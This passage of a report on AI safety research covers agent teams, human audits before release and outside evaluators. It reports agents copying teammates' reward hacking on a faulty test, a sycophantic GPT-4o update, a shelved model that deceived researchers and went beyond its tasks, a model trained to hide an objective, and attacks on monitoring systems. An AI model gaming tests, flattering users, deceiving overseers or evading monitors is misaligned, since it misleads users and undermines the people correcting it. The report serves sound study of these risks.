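An agent that stays within its assigned task may also be doing what its developers want. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that an agent that goes beyond its instructions can cause harm too. But they also told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem in any part of it, and this did not close the gap on the sepsis task. If narrow instructions fully explained the gap, the change should have helped more.

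### Why a safety lead worked better than peer review

Having agents check each other's work did not reliably bring the team back to the level of a single agent in any of the setups tested. The researchers gave each coder a dedicated reviewer, had the coders review one another, or made the manager review everything. A coder could not finish until the reviewer approved. The researchers also tried each setup with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A shared group chat helped somewhat with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

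The most reliable remedy combined two changes. The manager first wrote a safety specification for the whole system and gave it to all the coders. The manager also made one coder the safety lead, who was responsible for the finished system and could change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the safety level of single agents. On the news recommender, teams came within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points below it.

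The safety lead and the specification seem to work in different ways. With a safety lead, teams went back to testing the whole program and fixing the problems they found. The specification on its own hardly affected testing, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious. A program that treats more patients always scores higher on safety, so the researchers also compared the teams with single agents given extra safety instructions. This comparison makes it less likely that the combination worked only by telling the agents to care about safety.

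A third set of tests, on consulting proposals, gave similar results with Opus 4.1. The requests ranged from managing a factory's waste to evading sanctions, and an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethical score above a single consultant's. Another Claude model did the scoring. All the agents in the study were Claude models, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the remedy still needs testing on other companies' models.

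Peer review could fail in the grant office. Suppose one agent reads the invoices, another confirms who owns each house and a third judges the price. An applicant who owns her house submits a genuine invoice for a roof at a fair price of $9,000, but the roof is at a different address. If each agent had its own reviewer, the reviewers would find nothing wrong, and the office would still pay. An agent needs the job of checking whether the payment as a whole makes sense, and the power to stop it.

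### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can also copy each other's misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could pass only by writing code to fit the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

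Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, each agent could open a record of what its teammates had submitted. The figures for this model come from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
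| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a teammate's warning | 82% |
| The same cheat without a label, with the same warning | 20% |

The fourth row is the most troubling for anyone who relies on a reviewer. The AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, far better than most human reviewers in this field. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and about a third of the agents that saw it went on to cheat, a problem that an office measuring only the reviewer's accuracy would have missed.

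Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

The habit lasted only in some cases. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Starting each job with a fresh agent therefore seems a sensible precaution.

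Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold elsewhere, because Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. First, agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission. They copied identical code much more often when the record marked it as accepted. With no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents working alone still cheated after reading that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Second, a cheat may show agents a method. Honest code always failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat was the only example of something that worked. This would explain why so many agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected.

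Both explanations are probably partly true, and they suggest different remedies. If agents look for permission, the team should correct a wrong acceptance quickly and prominently, and several agents should object. In one experiment, a second warning cut the number of cheaters from 12 of 80 to 2. If agents look for a method, the team could record that a submission failed without showing its code. Admitting that the test is faulty also helps. A note saying so cut copying by GPT-4.1, an older model, from 86% to 44%.

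### Do the human terms fit?

Groupthink is a poor description of the review panels. Janis used the term for cohesive groups whose members want to stay in agreement, but Wei and colleagues' models made correlated errors even when they reviewed papers separately, as human reviewers might if they had studied from the same textbooks.

The convergence during discussion looks more like groupthink, but a model that changes its rating may be treating the other reviews as evidence, which would be reasonable if the reviews were independent. Discussion adds especially little when the models are identical. *The Cost Of Consensus* (2026) tested teams of ten copies of a small model and found that they did better when each copy corrected its own answers in isolation than when the copies debated without guidance. The copies could offer each other arguments but hardly any new knowledge.

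Diffusion of responsibility describes the sepsis teams better, if the term refers only to behaviour. In people, it means feeling less obliged to act, and nobody knows whether a model feels anything similar. Srinivasan and colleagues use it for agents that would prevent a harm when working alone but fail to do so in a team. The bystanders in the intercom experiment had all heard the emergency, whereas many coders never ran the program that would have revealed the problem. An experimenter could test whether the presence of others is enough to cause the failure by giving one agent the entire job and only telling it that eight others are checking too.

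Vaid compares the spread of cheating to the way people follow those around them. Some results support this. Agents copied a teammate's cheat in all 84 cases, but copied the same code in only 72 of 84 when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. In another experiment, though, attributing cheating code to an accepted teammate made no difference. The copying may depend as much on having a working example as on who wrote it, so "peer pressure" would be a misleading name for it.

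The human research is still a good source of ideas to test, and testing is easier with models. A model can do the same job alone and then in a team with no memory of the first attempt, which a human clerk can't do. An office could test each model it considers by running the same 200 old applications, some with known faults, through one agent and then through the full team, to see which faults only the single agent caught.

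## How teams of people audit AI models before release

A company's staff can't repeat a decision about releasing an AI model without remembering the first one. The public learns about these decisions from company announcements, news reports and the few outsiders whom companies let in. These sources usually show which checks took place, but rarely who kept quiet, who assumed that somebody else had looked, or who gave way to a senior colleague.

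OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such process in unusual detail. In spring 2025, people at the company weighed the results of four kinds of check before deciding whether to release each update of ChatGPT's main model. In offline evaluations, staff ran the update on fixed sets of questions. Experienced testers talked to it at length, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users. A small number of ordinary users then tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions by how people rate and use them.

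### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Before OpenAI launched the update, the offline evaluations generally looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, and a week later it called this the wrong decision.

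The measurements could show very little about sycophancy, even though they seemed more solid than a vague feeling. None of the launch tests tracked it, and the A/B test overlapped considerably with the training. One change in the update rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and the A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings, so a flattering model would tend to do well on both. The officers of the Royal Majesty were in a similar position when they checked their GPS against a chart they had filled in from the GPS. OpenAI doesn't make this connection itself, but it does say that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that the A/B test lacked the right signals.

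The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. That is hard to dispute in hindsight, but OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they felt that way about half of them, blocking every update that worried them would have stopped half the good ones. It would have been less disruptive for the testers to write 50 conversations in which a sensible adviser would disagree with the user, and count how often the old and new versions of the model did.

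It is tempting to explain the episode by whichever group failure one already has in mind. OpenAI's account supports only part of each explanation.

| Possible explanation | What OpenAI reports | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Shared expectation | The company expected a fairly subtle update. | Whether testers looked less hard because of it |
| Divided responsibility | Researchers were working on related problems, but their work was not yet part of the launch checks. | Whether anyone assumed that another team had sycophancy covered |
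| Rank | The testers' doubts reached the people deciding, who overruled them. | Who decided, and whether testers had toned their doubts down |

The testers voiced their doubts, so the account offers little evidence of groupthink in Janis's sense, but those doubts were vague. None of the hands-on testers explicitly mentioned sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. A more specific report, such as "it agrees with me when I'm wrong," would have given the company something to test.

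Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat issues such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. If OpenAI follows this policy, one kind of check can now stop a release even when the others show good results.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later the company made the opposite choice. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), the model had fallen short on safety. Summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that in internal tests the model had not followed instructions, had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October,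 and people expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

The most useful difference between the two cases is probably the type of evidence that something was wrong. In 2025, the people deciding had to weigh a feeling against numbers. In 2026, the company had tested specifically for the behaviour in question, and the model did badly. A "bar" also suggests that somebody had set a standard beforehand, which leaves less to argue about when the decision is made. Airlines use fixed heights on a landing approach for the same reason, although captains have sometimes continued past them.

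Other circumstances could explain the result, so it should not be credited to the 2025 reforms. A model that deceives its developers while working alone is more alarming than one that flatters. OpenAI was also under heavy public pressure because its AI agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it had a new flagship on sale with or without GPT-6.1. Nothing published shows whether anyone inside OpenAI argued for releasing GPT-6.1, or how close the decision was.

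### Four teams and one planted flaw

Case histories can't show how often audit teams miss serious problems, because nobody knows how many problems there were to find. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by deliberately planting a problem for auditors to find.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to seek high scores from a reward model and to hide this aim if anyone asked. A reward model is a second program that scores a language model's answers during training, and it makes mistakes. The researchers trained their language model on invented documents about supposed mistakes, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. It learned to seek high scores more generally, and also exploited mistakes that it had only read about.

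Four teams then investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its causes, without knowing what the researchers had done. Three teams had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read the replies, did not find it.

To find the answer, the successful teams searched the training data and wrote prompts designed to elicit revealing responses from the model. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to label.

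The researchers ran the teams separately, which showed that finding the flaw didn't depend on one gifted or lucky person. It also revealed that the team with the least access failed. A single joint team would presumably have found the flaw too, but anyone who was stuck would have heard the answer from the others, and nobody would have learned that they were stuck.

However, there were only four teams. If one of them was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the fourth team. Three successes out of three are also weak evidence of how reliable such teams are. If each had only a 37% chance of finding the flaw, all three would still succeed about one time in 20.

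The teams also knew they were playing an auditing game, so they must have suspected there was something to find. By contrast, staff checking a real model before a launch date have seen many models pass and may hope this one will too. The game included no model without a hidden aim, so its results can't show how often a team would report one that wasn't there. It also had no joint team for comparison, so the results can't show whether people would have been quicker working together.

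Beyond this game, there is hardly any controlled evidence on how human teams audit AI models. No published experiment seems to have tested what happens when auditors first see a colleague's favourable report, or when a senior person has already said that the model is ready. Both would be easy to test. A company could give a dozen small teams a mixture of sound and doctored models to audit, and first show half of the teams a confident report that their models are clean. Until somebody does that, the case for worrying about these effects in AI companies rests on studies of nurses, pilots and students.

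### What outside evaluators get to see

In an ordinary release, the company has the weights and training data, while outsiders have often had only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model comes too late. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, and some of the worst risks could arise then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, which outsiders can't learn from the model. Models may also recognise that someone is testing them. According to Apollo Research, tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble began much earlier in development.

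Companies have their own reasons to want outside auditors. OpenAI lists protection against "self-confirmation" as one benefit of using them. Self-confirmation is a risk because people who have spent months improving a model share an expectation, with good reason, that it will be better.

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators work within their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members have company equipment and desks. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

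OpenAI's version is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the methods meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told reporters that the arrangement falls well short of this, objecting that only two of the four organisations really seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,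 2026) agrees that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge but is glad that it chose good evaluators without being forced to.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to talk to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

Under one of the rules, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A company has legitimate secrets to protect, and it may want to correct an employee who has misunderstood something. But an employee with an awkward concern is the most likely to want to talk privately first. There is no evidence that the rule has silenced anyone, though such an effect would be hard to detect.

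### Who may publish and who may redact

An evaluator who finds a problem also needs to be able to tell people about it. The terms on disclosure differ between agreements, and Anthropic's changed within a few weeks.

| Review | What the evaluators could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Only the internal version of Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. |
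| METR on automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information. METR could disclose this and say whether its findings depended on what was missing. |
| Embedded assessments at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research can publicly explain the limits of its work. |

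For the case in the first row, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that METR changed some details after the company's comments but none of its conclusions. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because evaluators who know about it may write more cautiously. Readers also can't tell how many reviews a company has blocked. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has given up its veto for the METR team now working inside the company.

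Anthropic still controls much of the evidence. For the November assessment, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

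A British parliamentary committee asked why material was missing. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied in a letter of 4 December that it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White declined to give it to the committee and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

This is a serious reason, because if the secret is how to build powerful AI faster, publishing it could worsen the risk that METR was studying. But withholding it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early for that. Auditors can certify a company's accounts because accountants have settled methods, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence made public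 so that other people can argue about it.

### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

METR has publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research, because its best one could not easily do the job of a junior researcher at the company. Most tests of this ability had become too easy to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

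The 16 people who gave opinions were colleagues who used the same models at the same company, and presumably talked to each other about them. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, an invented figure, their 16 opinions would be about as informative as three independent ones.

The August report led to a subtler disagreement. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

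In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed. The dates alone don't show that METR changed Anthropic's view.

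This could have happened without bad faith on Anthropic's part, because when an estimate is almost exactly at a threshold, people who would prefer to be below it can honestly read it as below. An outsider with no product to launch is useful then. A reader who had only the public version could not have caught the difference.

METR reached its figure independently but used Anthropic's own data, so a mistake in the company's records could have misled both organizations. METR's interviews and its own knowledge of the models offer some protection against this. METR also reported the doubling as the view of most of the staff who had worked on the assessment, which shows that they were not unanimous, and few teams in this field disclose that much.

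### How independent is an evaluator who works down the hall?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and close ties to the company, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

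Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced its terms, but the terms address only part of what Gyges raised. Anthropic can no longer veto a report by the embedded team, but it still decides whether to have such a team. METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for money, since it runs on donations and received only free use of Anthropic's models for the November assessment. But METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its relationships with companies shaped how it worked.

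A shared background may be a bigger danger than friendship. People who trained in the same places and read the same papers can share a blind spot even when they are willing to criticise each other. Embedding evaluators in a company might add to this, since an evaluator who spends months among its engineers will pick up their sense of what is normal. That is an inference from other kinds of team, and no study has measured it in teams that audit AI models.

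Some evidence suggests that outsiders notice problems that a company's own staff miss. METR's *Updates* page describes two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outsiders attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic, and another, working with someone from Redwood Research, found a number at OpenAI. Nobody gave an equally skilled insider the same three weeks and the same instructions, so having the time may have mattered more than being an outsider.

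A second evaluator could partly make up for redactions. It would read the same unredacted evidence as METR and record its conclusions before seeing METR's, much as the teams in the auditing game worked separately. The public could then see whether the two agreed, without Anthropic publishing anything secret. The second evaluator's staff would need to have different training and social circles from METR's, or agreement between the two would be weak evidence that their conclusions were right.
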